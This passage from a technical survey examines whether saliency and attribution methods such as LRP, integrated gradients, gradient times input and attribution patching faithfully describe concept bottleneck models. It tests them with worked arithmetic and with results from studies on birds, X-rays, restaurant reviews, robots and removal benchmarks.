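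On a single linear layer, LRP gives each concept its weight times its score, divided by the sum of these products over all concepts. The relevance values in the oriole maps add up to 1, so they are shares of that sum. When the sum is negative, dividing by it reverses every sign.

Suppose that "yellow belly" is present, with a logit of 4 and a weight of 1, and "yellow back" is absent, with a logit of −4 and a weight of 1.5. The belly adds 4 to the oriole's logit and the back subtracts 6, for a total of −2. Dividing by this total gives the belly a share of 4/(−2) = −2 and the back a share of −6/(−2) = 3. On the map, the yellow belly then appears to count against the oriole and the missing yellow back in its favour, when the opposite is true. Multiplying the shares by the total of −2 would restore the right signs.

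The published numbers follow this pattern. In the sequential model's oriole map, the relevance of the present concepts sums to about −2 and that of the absent concepts to about 3.

The winning species has a negative total, apparently because the calculation left out all the negative weights. In the same map, 57 of the 112 concepts have a relevance of exactly zero, including "white wing", which *g* was certain was present. A linear layer trained in the ordinary way almost never has weights of exactly zero, and all the other relevance values are consistent with positive weights. The paper describes a version of LRP that keeps negative weights, so the software may have caused the omission.

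Leaving them out matters because a negative weight times a negative logit is positive, so the absence of these concepts raises the oriole's logit. Without them, the total includes only absent concepts that lower the oriole's logit, which makes a negative total much more likely. The maps that seemed to show a model relying on absence had omitted the absent concepts that supported its prediction.

We can test this explanation on the joint model without a sigmoid, because the paper's appendix lists its scores and relevance values for four photographs. Dividing a concept's relevance by its logit should give a number proportional to its weight. We can also use these numbers to calculate the weighted average logit of the concepts with positive weights. This average has the same sign as the total, so we expect the map to be reversed whenever the average is negative.

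| Photograph | Average logit of positively weighted concepts | Relevance of present concepts | Largest relevance, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore oriole | −1.27 | negative | 0.28 |
| Grey, duck-shaped bird | −0.07 | negative | 5.7 |
| Herring gull | −1.46 | negative | 0.13 |
| Hooded merganser | +0.36 | positive | 2.3 |

The merganser, the exception that Furby and colleagues noticed, is the only one of the four birds with a positive total. Its values are also about twenty times the oriole's because its total is closer to zero, and dividing by a total closer to zero gives larger results. These larger values don't mean that the model relied more heavily on the merganser's concepts.

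The arithmetic therefore explains the signs of these maps, including the exception, without assuming any special role for absent concepts. It doesn't explain why training produced these weights, but the weights are less strange than the maps. The independent and sequential models share *g*, so their label predictors receive the same concept predictions for the oriole. The next table compares the two models' relevance values with each concept's share of the total positive weight in the oriole's row.

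| Concept | Predicted | Relevance, independent | Relevance, sequential | Weight share, independent | Weight share, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow underparts | present | 0.07 | −0.19 | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| Striped wing | present | 0.07 | −0.20 | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Multicoloured tail | present | 0.07 | −0.14 | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| Grey bill | present | 0.06 | −0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Yellow belly | present | 0.06 | −0.13 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
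| Yellow back | absent | 0 | 0.19 | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| Blue crown | absent | 0 | 0.19 | 0.3% | 2.9% |

Both models give large positive weights to the same features of the bird, even though the relevance values make the models look like opposites. The five concepts with the largest weights in the independent model are all among the top six in the sequential model. This is only one species, but it shows why low agreement between maps, like the agreement Margeloiu and colleagues measured, doesn't necessarily mean that two label predictors treat the concepts very differently.

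Furby and colleagues publish each concept's share of the weight as its "contribution" to the classification, although they describe these contributions as proportions of relevance. In the joint model, for example, "yellow belly" and "grey leg" have relevance values of −0.280 and −0.211 and logits of 6.12 and 5.65. Dividing each relevance value by its logit gives weights of −0.046 and −0.037, which are in the same ratio as the published contributions of 5.8% and 4.7%.

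This makes them more useful in one respect, because when *f* receives probabilities, a concept's weight is its flip effect on the logit, so the percentages rank the positive flip effects correctly. They still omit every concept that would lower the logit, and they don't show how much each concept contributed to the actual prediction. The paper counts 38 contributing concepts for the independent model's oriole prediction, but *g* predicted that 14 of them were absent, with scores of 0.0, so they added nothing to the logit.

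The names in the main text don't match the appendix either. The text gives the three largest contributions to this prediction as white upperparts (6.04%), a yellow primary colour (5.83%) and a multicoloured tail (5.39%). In the appendix, the top three are yellow underparts, a striped wing and a multicoloured tail, with the percentages in the table above. The appendix lists white upperparts and a yellow primary colour as absent, with a contribution of zero. The text may describe another training run, or someone may have attached the wrong names to the numbers. A user who relied on the text to choose which concepts to correct would start with two that had no effect on this model's prediction.

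### Pixel maps of the concept predictor

Both studies are better known for their pixel maps, which trace a concept score back to the photograph. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird and that those for "leg colour" missed the leg. Furby and colleagues found the same spread with LRP, often with strong relevance on the eye regardless of the concept. They also found that, in images 299 pixels wide, the most relevant pixel was on average around 100 pixels from the body part the concept refers to for LRP, and about a third farther for IG.

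These are maps of *g*, so they can't show whether *f* relies on the resulting scores. If a model computed the wing colour score from the eye and its prediction depended heavily on that score, a map of *f* would correctly give "black wing" a long bar. The pixel maps instead help show whether the score represents the concept it is named after.

Part of the problem is the bird data, because all images of a CUB species have the same concept labels. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, trained CBMs on synthetic pictures of three playing cards, with the individual cards as concepts and the poker hand as the label. When the cards appeared in many combinations, 70–80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the right card. When each type of hand always had the same three cards, most of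 the maps no longer singled out the right card. The two and four of hearts, for instance, only appeared together, so either could serve as evidence for the other. The models in this version still predicted 99.99% of the concepts correctly, so high concept accuracy doesn't guarantee that *g* relies on the right object.

The same paper found a similar but weaker pattern in chest X-rays. Models trained with separate annotations for each image produced different maps for different concepts, while models trained on a few fixed combinations of concepts highlighted much the same area for every concept.

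A saliency map of *g* may itself be unreliable, so in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) instead altered input features that should be irrelevant to a concept and measured how much its score changed. In one test they searched for the most damaging change outside the concept's own region, in another they compared examples with the same true value for the concept, and in a third they masked the regions of unrelated concepts. Many of the models' scores were unstable. Raman and colleagues distinguish this problem from leakage, because a score can depend on the wrong part of the picture without carrying extra information about the label. In the poker example, a model that recognised the two of hearts from the pixels of the four would give the correct score for every hand in its training data.

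### Gradients as importance weights in newer systems

Some recent systems use the concept-to-label step to decide which concepts an explanation should emphasise. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) explains image classifiers with line drawings. One version recognises six facial expressions from facial action units, which are muscle movements such as a raised inner eyebrow or a dropped jaw. It measures each action unit's importance by the gradient of the predicted expression with respect to that unit. It then multiplies each unit's pixel map by this gradient, sums the maps and sets negative values to zero. The combined map determines which lines of the face the drawing starts from.

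If *f* is a single linear layer and the output is a logit, these gradients are the same for every face with the same predicted expression. If the concept "raised eyebrow" is important for "surprised" in general, it would have the same weight on a surprised face without a raised eyebrow. The concept's pixel map may be faint for that face, but the weighting doesn't stop it from highlighting the eyebrows.

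The evaluation of the face drawings measured their visual complexity, how closely they matched the photograph and the predicted expression, and how well people could interpret them. In the main user study, 176 participants saw each picture for a fraction of a second, then chose the expression and the action units it conveyed. At the shortest exposure, 33 milliseconds, the drawings conveyed the predicted expression better than the original photographs did.

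This is evidence that the drawings communicate well, but it doesn't validate the gradients. After choosing the initial lines, *SketchXplain* adjusts the drawing to better match the name of the predicted expression, as measured by CLIP, so people could recognise "happy" in the result even if the gradients had ranked the action units badly. Testing the gradients directly would take little compute. With the 12 action units listed in the paper, 13 runs of *f* would give every flip effect for a face, and the researchers could compare these effects with the gradients or use them as the weights.

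*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the concept-to-label step in a similar way. It produces a pixel map for each concept and combines these into a map for the predicted class, using the weights of its linear classifier. Those weights are the gradients of the class logit, so they reflect how sensitive the logit is to each concept, not how much each concept contributed to this prediction.

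They score the class maps by their overlap with the object's outline and by how masking the image with the map changes the class probability. Both tests evaluate which pixels the map highlights, so a map can do well even if the concepts are weighted wrongly. If the maps for "wings", "beak" and "tail" all highlight the whole bird, combining them with any set of positive weights will produce a good map of the bird.

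## Experiments in which the true effect of a concept is known

When a saliency map looks wrong, either the map misrepresents the model or the model has learned something strange. Furby and colleagues could not tell from the maps alone which explanation was right for their Baltimore oriole. An experimenter can separate the two by training a model to rely on a chosen feature. For example, researchers could add a hospital tag to the training X-rays of one class and confirm that pasting the tag onto a new X-ray changes the model's prediction. They would then know, before computing any map, that the model relies on the tag.

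### Three effects of one concept

"The effect of a concept" can mean its effect in the world, its effect on the whole model or its effect through *f* alone. A synthetic dataset in *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these effects can differ. A CBM classifies small pictures of cartoon robots as one of two types, Glorps or Drents. The researchers wrote the rule that determines the type. Every robot starts with a score of −16.5. A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears each add 6, pointy feet add 8, knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2. The log-odds that the robot is a Glorp are 4.2 times the total.

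The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the concept predictor *g* detects knees no better than chance. The label predictor *f* is a logistic regression trained on the correct annotations, so it still learned that knees make a Glorp less likely.

| Effect | What changes | What one measures | Result for knees |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the world | The robot has knees | Its true type | The log-odds of a Glorp fall by 12.6 |
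| On the whole model | The picture shows knees | The model's prediction | No consistent change, because *g* cannot see them |
| Through *f* alone | The knee score goes from 0 to 1 and the other scores stay fixed | The output of *f* | The log-odds fall, because the weight is negative |

A gradient map of *f* would give knees a negative bar, which is correct for *f*, but a user who drew knees on a robot to test the map would see no consistent effect. In another experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues required the knee weight to be at least zero, as a designer might if they believed that knees could not count against a robot being a Glorp. After training, the weight was exactly zero. The map of this *f* would correctly show no effect for knees, although they still matter in the world.

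Elbows affect the true type too, but the researchers left them out of the concept list. A robot with a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, flat feet and none of the other features has a score of 18 − 16.5 = 1.5, which makes it a Glorp with a probability of 99.8%. Elbows would lower the score to −0.5 and the probability to 11%. The seven listed concepts are the same with or without elbows, so *f* gives both robots the same prediction and the same map.

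A less obvious gap appears when the concept list is too specific. In one version, six foot shapes that occur in the training data replace the single concept "pointy feet". About 40% of the test robots have other foot shapes, so all six of their scores should be zero, even if their feet are pointy. Given the correct value for every concept, the CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. For a robot with an unfamiliar kind of pointy foot, gradient times input would give its feet no importance. That is correct as a measure of the effect of removing concepts from *f*, but pointy feet have the largest weight in the true rule.

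Skirzyński and colleagues compared models and ways of correcting their concepts, not saliency maps. With a linear *f*, comparing the map with the rule would mostly test the training, because bars that were not in the proportions 6, 8 and −3 would reflect errors in the learned weights. Their other task, checking Sudoku boards, has a nonlinear rule. It is an AND of 27 concepts, because a board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct. On a valid board, breaking any one constraint changes the answer, so every flip effect is 1. If *f* were the product of the 27 scores, IG with an all-zero baseline would give each constraint only 1/27. A multilayer *f* trained on this task would therefore be a good test for maps.

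The robots also provide a check on whether *f* uses more than the yes-or-no value of a concept. For one set of models, whose concept labels came from CLIP, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced selected scores with the model's own answers, rounded to "yes" or "no". This changed no answers, but the CBM's accuracy on the affected robots fell by 11 percentage points, compared with a fall of 15 points when they supplied the true answers. They attribute the loss to leakage, but this CBM represents "yes" and "no" by unusually high and low scores, which may have contributed.

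### Planted signals in X-rays and dog photographs

The best-known test of gradient maps with a planted correct answer used pixels. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used hand X-rays grouped by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. None of these has any real connection with the class.

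To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the chosen class, added the signal, and counted how many predictions switched to that class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class. The experiment therefore establishes the signal's effect on the whole model, but not that the bones or the dog have no influence.

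They computed plain gradients, SmoothGrad, IG and Guided Backpropagation for images with the tag, then compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. They measured similarity with SSIM, as in the randomization tests, and treated values from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and values above 0.75 as high. In each cell below, the first number is for models that rely on the tag and the second is for normal models.

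| Map | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| IG | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model relies on it, but they highlight it nearly as much for normal models, so the first numbers alone are not enough to conclude that the maps work. For the dogs, the plain gradient resembled the ideal map more closely when the model ignored the tag. The gradient is still right about the effect of tiny changes to the tag's pixels, but this doesn't establish that the tag as a whole matters.

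All the maps did badly on the blurred background, even with models that relied on it. The maps' similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may have only ordinary images to inspect. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the maps of spurious and normal models on images without the signal. They reasoned that similar maps would give a user no warning. For the tag, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation, but only 0.32 to 0.42 with the other three methods. They conclude that none of the methods reveals the problem. The low values don't clearly support this, because on their scale a low value means that the maps differ. The low values also don't show that a user would notice anything, since gradient maps of two normal models might differ just as much. None of their measures compares two normal models.

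They also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how a class score changes along a concept's CAV, its direction in a hidden layer. When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they could not distinguish a spurious model from a normal one. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the pixel maps.

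Influence functions rank training images by their effect on the model's error for a test image. When the test image contained the signal, more of the highest-ranked training images contained it too. More of them also belonged to the same class as the test image, which researchers usually treat as a sign of a good model. A user who didn't suspect the signal could therefore become more confident in the spurious model.

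In one study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
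|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had a warning and saw TCAV results gave the spurious model a median rating below the middle of the scale. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV still helped somewhat, as each lowered the spurious model's median by a point and left the normal model's unchanged. However, a rating of 3 means that participants were undecided about a model that should not be in use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the signal is unknown, is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective".

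The false alarms do not carry over directly to a concept map. A pixel gradient is hard to check because a tag covers many pixels and no single pixel has a natural "absent" value. In a CBM with "hospital tag" among its concepts, one extra run of *f* would give the effect of flipping that concept. The problem of the unknown signal is worse for concept maps, though. A tag that is not on the concept list has no bar, but it could still raise the predicted severity by raising the "bone spurs" score that *g* computes. The map of *f* would then show a long bar for bone spurs, which would be correct for *f* but would not reveal the tag's influence.

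### Rewritten restaurant reviews

Changing a concept such as the quality of the food in a review usually takes a person, which makes it harder than pasting a tag onto a picture. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each edit made the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise positive or negative, or removed any mention of it, and kept everything else the same. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five people rated each text from one to five stars, and five labelled its opinion on each aspect. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

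Researchers can use the dataset to find two of the three effects. The change in the human ratings estimates the effect of a concept in the world, or at least on readers. Running a trained model on both versions of a review gives the effect on the whole model. The table compares the two effects of changing an opinion from negative to positive, using BERT, a language model that the researchers trained to predict the number of stars.

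| Concept | Change in human rating (stars) | Change in BERT's rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT overestimates the effect of service by nearly half a star. An explanation that gave service 1.42 would therefore describe BERT accurately but not readers, and without the rewritten reviews a critic might blame the explanation for the error. The effect also depends on how the concept is changed. Turning praise for the food into a complaint lowers BERT's rating by 1.90 stars, while deleting the praise lowers it by only 0.82. Using a score of zero for both "bad food" and "food not mentioned" would hide this difference.

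Abraham and colleagues then used seven methods to predict how each edit would change the model's probabilities for the five ratings. The cosine error below scores only the direction of the predicted change, not its size. It is 0 for the right direction, 1 for an unrelated one and 2 for the opposite one.

| Method | How it predicts the effect on BERT | Cosine error |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the concept from the text's internal representation by linear projection | 0.59 |
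| Approximate counterfactual | Runs BERT on another real review with the desired opinions | 0.61 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple model that predicts BERT's output from the four concepts | 0.63 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with different opinions | 0.72 |
| CausaLM | Trains a second language model that lacks the concept | 0.78 |
| TCAV | Multiplies the gradient by a concept direction | 1.00 |
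| Random prediction | | 1.00 |
| ConceptSHAP | Computes Shapley values over concept directions | 1.11 |

TCAV, the only gradient-based method in the comparison, did no better than chance, and it stayed within 0.02 of chance for the other three language models. On an easier task with only positive and negative reviews, its error was fairly low when the error measure also included the size of the change. That may be because TCAV predicted almost no change, which is often correct with only two classes.

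Part of the failure comes from the setup. The researchers defined the TCAV direction for food by separating reviews that mention food from those that don't, so it represents whether a review mentions food, not whether the food is good. TCAV also received no information about the intended edit. For a review that doesn't mention food, it makes the same prediction whether the edit adds praise or a complaint, though these should move the rating in opposite directions. This can't be the whole explanation, because INLP didn't receive that information either and had the lowest error on BERT. Abraham and colleagues leave the cause open.

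In a CBM, each concept has its own coordinate, so there is no need to find the right direction, and the user can choose the old and new values. CEBaB's result for TCAV is therefore weak evidence about gradient maps of *f*, which the study did not test. The dataset would still be useful for checking a CBM, because an edit can change several concept scores at once.

Suppose a CBM predicts a rating of 1 + 1.5 × food + 1 × service, and someone rewrites a complaint about the food as praise. The food score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, but the warmer tone also raises the service score from 0.5 to 0.7. The prediction rises by 1.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.4 stars. The map of *f* is exact, and it gives the full 1.4 if the user enters both changes. A user who looks only at the food bar will expect 1.2, because that bar leaves out the 0.2 that comes from *g* raising the service score.

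### How much of the effect each concept carries

Measuring the effect through *f* alone requires only extra runs of *f*, not planted data. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* and trained a model to control it. They state that these are effects of the model's concepts on its output, not effects of the input or the world. Like Skirzyński and colleagues, they tested models, not gradient maps.

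The CCW-Net model takes the features of an existing network and computes a low-dimensional vector for each concept. The vector's length represents whether the concept is present, and its direction can represent how the concept appears. A small attention layer then forms weighted combinations of these vectors to produce the output. Extra training losses penalise the model if absent concepts affect the output or if the present concepts are not enough to produce the right answer.

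On CUB, where Rountree and colleagues did not use these extra losses, they set each concept to "absent" in turn and measured the change in output. They then calculated what share of the summed changes came from concepts that the annotations list as present. This share was 91.3% for CCW-Net and 41.6% for an ordinary CBM, although the CBM predicted 97.7% of its concepts correctly. They conclude that accurate concept predictions do not guarantee that the output depends on the concepts that are present.

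In the CBM, present concepts' share of the total effect (41.6%) is low partly because few concepts are present. In the paper's version of the data, an average photograph has only about seven of the 112 concepts, so absent concepts outnumber present ones by 15 to 1. A typical present concept still had roughly 11 times the effect of a typical absent one in the CBM, and about 160 times in CCW-Net.

The measure also cannot show whether a model relies on absence. Setting a concept to absent changes nothing if its score is already exactly zero. Any CBM with correct hard scores would therefore reach 100%, including the goldfinch model, in which adding a red wing lowers the logit by 1.5. The CBM's 58.4% for absent concepts must come from scores that were not quite zero or that *g* predicted incorrectly. If *f* is linear, gradient times input exactly predicts how much the logit changes when each of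 these scores is set to zero.

For two control tasks, Rountree and colleagues used a different test that avoids artificial zeros. One task is to steer an aircraft that follows another. Its concepts are "climb", "dive", "lead pursuit" (the nose points ahead of the other aircraft) and "lag pursuit" (the nose points behind it). They compared similar situations that differ in one concept, such as lead and lag pursuit during a climb. They built mixed concept vectors from the two situations, ran the output layer on them and recorded how much of the change in output passes through each concept. In this example, "dive" is absent from both situations, so any change that passes through it comes from something other than its label.

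Present concepts carried 94.5% of the effect in CCW-Net and 88.1% in a version trained without the extra losses. In an earlier model, CW-Net, they carried 50.0%, the share expected if the effect were spread evenly over two present and two absent concepts, even though CW-Net predicted its two pairs of concepts with 91% and 98% accuracy. In a larger version of CCW-Net, 10% noise in the training labels reduced the share from 97.3% to 71.6%, but accuracy on the pursuit concepts again stayed high, falling only from 96.4% to 96.2%.

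These results apply more directly to concept maps than results on pixels or text embeddings do, because the researchers change the same concept representations that *f* receives. In the aircraft model, however, each concept is a vector of 16 numbers, so a gradient map would have 16 values per concept and the user would have to decide how to combine them into one bar.

Rountree and colleagues also added a placebo concept to the aircraft task. In a version of CCW-Net trained without the extra losses, the placebo accounted for 98.2% of the effect. Adding the losses reduced this to 28.2%. An accurate map of the model trained without them would show the placebo with by far the longest bar, and a user who judged the map by common sense would probably conclude that the map was wrong.

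## Removing concepts and watching the prediction

Rountree and colleagues switched concepts to "absent" to find out what their models depend on. We can test a saliency map the same way, by removing the concepts it ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes more than when we remove others. This test needs no planted signal, only extra runs of *f*, but the result depends on what value replaces a removed concept's score.

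### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose a model computes the goldfinch logit from five hard concepts, yellow belly (*c*₁), yellow breast (*c*₂), black wing (*c*₃), cone-shaped bill (*c*₄) and black crown (*c*₅):

5 × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ − *c*₁*c*₂) + 2*c*₃ + *c*₄ + 0.5*c*₅.

The bracket is an OR, so a yellow belly or a yellow breast is enough to add 5. A photograph that shows all five features has a logit of 8.5.

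We set the concepts to zero one at a time in the map's order, or restore them in that order, and record the logit after each step, as in the deletion and insertion scores of Fel and colleagues. The area under the resulting curve is the average logit. If the map ranks the concepts well, this average should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

For this photograph, gradient times input gives (0, 0, 2, 1, 0.5), and IG from an all-zero baseline gives (2.5, 2.5, 2, 1, 0.5). If we remove the highest-scoring concepts first, we start with the black wing and end with the two yellow features under gradient times input, but start with the yellow features under IG.

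| Concepts removed or restored | Deletion, gradient times input | Deletion, IG | Insertion, gradient times input | Insertion, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Area | 5.25 | 3.65 | 4.25 | 5.85 |

IG scores best on both curves, although it predicts that removing the yellow belly alone will lower the logit by 2.5, and the logit does not change. Gradient times input predicts the effects of all five single removals exactly but scores worse. The curves test cumulative removals in one particular order, and they use only the ranking of the concepts, so doubling the yellow belly's value in the IG map would not change IG's score.

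The best ranking can also differ between the two curves. Here, the best order for deletion removes both yellow features first. The best order for insertion restores one yellow feature first and the other last, which gives an area of 6.55. If *f* is linear, one ranking is optimal for both curves.

### Gradient times input as an estimate of removal

If *f* is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives the drop in output when we set *cⱼ* to zero:

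drop = *cⱼ* × ∂*f*/∂*cⱼ* − ½ × *cⱼ*² × ∂²*f*/∂*cⱼ*² + …

The first term is gradient times input, and the remaining terms are its error.

Researchers who study language models call the same approximation attribution patching. It estimates the results of activation patching, in which they replace one internal activation with its value from a different prompt and measure the change in output, using a separate run for each component. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change in the activation, so one backward pass estimates the effects of all components. If the replacement value is zero, the estimate is gradient times input with the opposite sign. The known failures of attribution patching therefore apply to concept maps too.

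One of these failures is saturation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a finding by Kramár and colleagues (2024) that attribution patching misses saturated attention. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much one position in a text draws on another. At a weight of 0.001, the curve relating the weight to its underlying score is almost flat. Raising the score by 6.9 would bring the weight to about one half, but extrapolating from the gradient gives a rise of only 0.007. A label predictor with a sigmoid has the same flat regions.

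Kramár and colleagues also identified cancellation, in which a component affects the output along several paths whose effects nearly offset each other. Suppose a concept with value *c* raises the output by 3*c* through one part of *f* and lowers it by 1.5*c*² through another. At *c* = 1 the slopes are 3 and −3, so gradient times input is zero, but removing the concept lowers the output by 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

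In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) add the second-order term to the estimate, which requires one more backward pass. In the cancellation example, the second derivative is −3, so the correction is exactly the missing 1.5. For large changes, they split the step into smaller ones and correct each in turn. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. As a warning sign, they propose the ratio of the second-order term's size to the first-order estimate's size. A ratio near 1 means curvature could change the estimate's size or even its sign.

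Most of the error came from the network after the component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. So in a CBM, checking the first layer of *f* for strong nonlinearity would be a poor way to tell whether the map is reliable.

The correction assumes a smooth function, but many label predictors use ReLUs. When a knee has a spur on the inner side only, the gradient and second derivatives of the earlier model 1 − ReLU(1 − 2*c*₁ − 2*c*₂) are zero. The corrected estimate is therefore zero, but removing the spur lowers the output by 1. Five smaller steps would estimate the drop as 0.8, while a single run of *f* with the spur removed gives it exactly.

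Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors follow a pattern. In an illustration on the language model GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and each component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. The researchers measured some effects exactly and used the errors in those estimates to correct the other estimates. This reduced the error in the components' average effects by 75% to 79% on a task of completing factual statements.

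Such savings matter for a model with tens of thousands of components per layer. A CBM with 112 concepts doesn't need them, because measuring the effect of removing each concept takes only 113 runs of *f*. The recurring errors still suggest that comparing the map with exact removals on a few hundred photographs might show which concepts regularly get the wrong bar.

### Removal tests on trained concept models

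*CBM-Bench* ranks concepts by measured effects instead of gradients. For each class, it sets one concept at a time to zero, records the absolute change in the true class's logit and averages this change over the class's images. It then removes the concepts in ranked order and tracks classification accuracy. If *f* is linear, the change in the logit equals the absolute value of gradient times input, so averaging the maps of these absolute values over the class's images would give the same ranking.

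The benchmark covers six kinds of CBM. An autoregressive CBM predicts concepts one after another, and two stochastic CBMs model correlations between concepts. These three pass hard concepts to *f*. The standard CBM and the minimal CBM pass soft scores, and training discourages the minimal CBM from storing extra information. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector, here of 16 numbers. Besides CUB, the benchmark uses PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, two photo collections with labelled object parts. Each cell gives the accuracy with all concepts, followed by the deletion area.

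| Model | Concepts | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive CBM | hard | 72% / 0.088 | 9% / 0.010 | 58% / 0.127 |
| Stochastic CBM, correlations vary by image | hard | 73% / 0.071 | 10% / 0.010 | 70% / 0.191 |
| Stochastic CBM, fixed correlations | hard | 73% / 0.074 | 10% / 0.008 | 52% / 0.112 |
| Standard CBM | soft | 70% / 0.097 | 71% / 0.062 | 80% / 0.111 |
| Minimal CBM | soft | 74% / 0.114 | 72% / 0.089 | 83% / 0.143 |
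| CEM | vectors | 73% / 0.465 | 75% / 0.502 | 81% / 0.417 |

On CUB, the hard models decline fastest and the CEM declines by far the least. *CBM-Bench* concludes that hard models rely on a few concepts, while soft models, and the CEM most of all, spread the relevant information across many.

The result for the CEM holds on all three datasets, but the result for hard models does not. On PartImageNet, the hard models start at about 10% accuracy because 40 concepts are too few to separate 158 classes, so their deletion areas were bound to be small. Dividing each area by the starting accuracy makes the comparison fairer. On PartImageNet, this gives 8% to 11% for the hard models and 9% for the standard CBM. On Pascal-Part, it gives 22% to 27% for the hard models and 14% for the standard CBM, so the hard models' accuracy falls more slowly there.

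The hard models' fast decline on CUB may be partly due to how their concepts are coded. Absent concepts are already zero in these models, so the curve reaches its final value once the present concepts are removed. In a model that takes logits, removal also changes the values of absent concepts.

The insertion results point to another problem. The standard CBM has an insertion area of 0.742 on CUB, but its accuracy with every concept in place is only 70%. Since the area is the average accuracy as concepts are restored, the model must have been more accurate with some concepts missing than with all of them. This is probably because the order of restoration depends on the bird's true species. When the bird is a goldfinch, the concepts that matter most for goldfinches are restored first, which gives the model information about the answer.

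The choice of saliency method changed the ranking of models in the *CBM-Bench* pixel maps of *g*, and it can also change the verdict on a single model. The benchmark measures the share of positive importance that falls on the right part of the bird. For the same standard CBM on CUB, that share was 0.652 with Guided Grad-CAM, 0.280 with Grad-CAM and 0.219 with gradient times input. Depending on the method, a user could conclude that the model predicts concepts mostly from the right part of the bird or mostly from other parts of the image. These numbers concern *g*, but they are a good reason not to judge either step of a CBM by one map.

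### Contributions that add up to the logit

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) designed an image classifier whose concept contributions can be calculated without approximation. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features. These concepts, which are unnamed at first, are the only input to the later layers. Those layers use B-cos units, which multiply an ordinary weighted sum by a factor that measures how well the input lines up with the weights. For any one image, the later layers act like a single list of weights. Each concept's contribution is its weight times its strength, and the contributions add up exactly to the logit.

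In concept deletion tests on ImageNet classifiers, removing concepts in order of contribution lowered both the top logit and the accuracy much faster than removing them in order of saliency scores or Sobol indices. Sobol indices measure how much the output varies when a concept varies at random. The advantage was largest in earlier layers, where more nonlinear computation separates the concepts from the logit.

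In *FaCT*, the contributions sum exactly to the output, but a concept's contribution may not equal the drop in output when that concept is removed, because the effective weights change with the input. For example, a B-cos unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) multiplies the weighted sum by the cosine of the angle between input and weights. For the concept scores (1, 1), the sum is 1.4 and the cosine is 0.99, so the output is 1.39, with contributions of 0.59 and 0.79. Removing the second concept lowers both the sum and the cosine to 0.6, so the output falls to 0.36. That is a drop of 1.03, although the concept's contribution was 0.79. The contributions still rank the two concepts correctly, and a deletion curve tests only that ranking.

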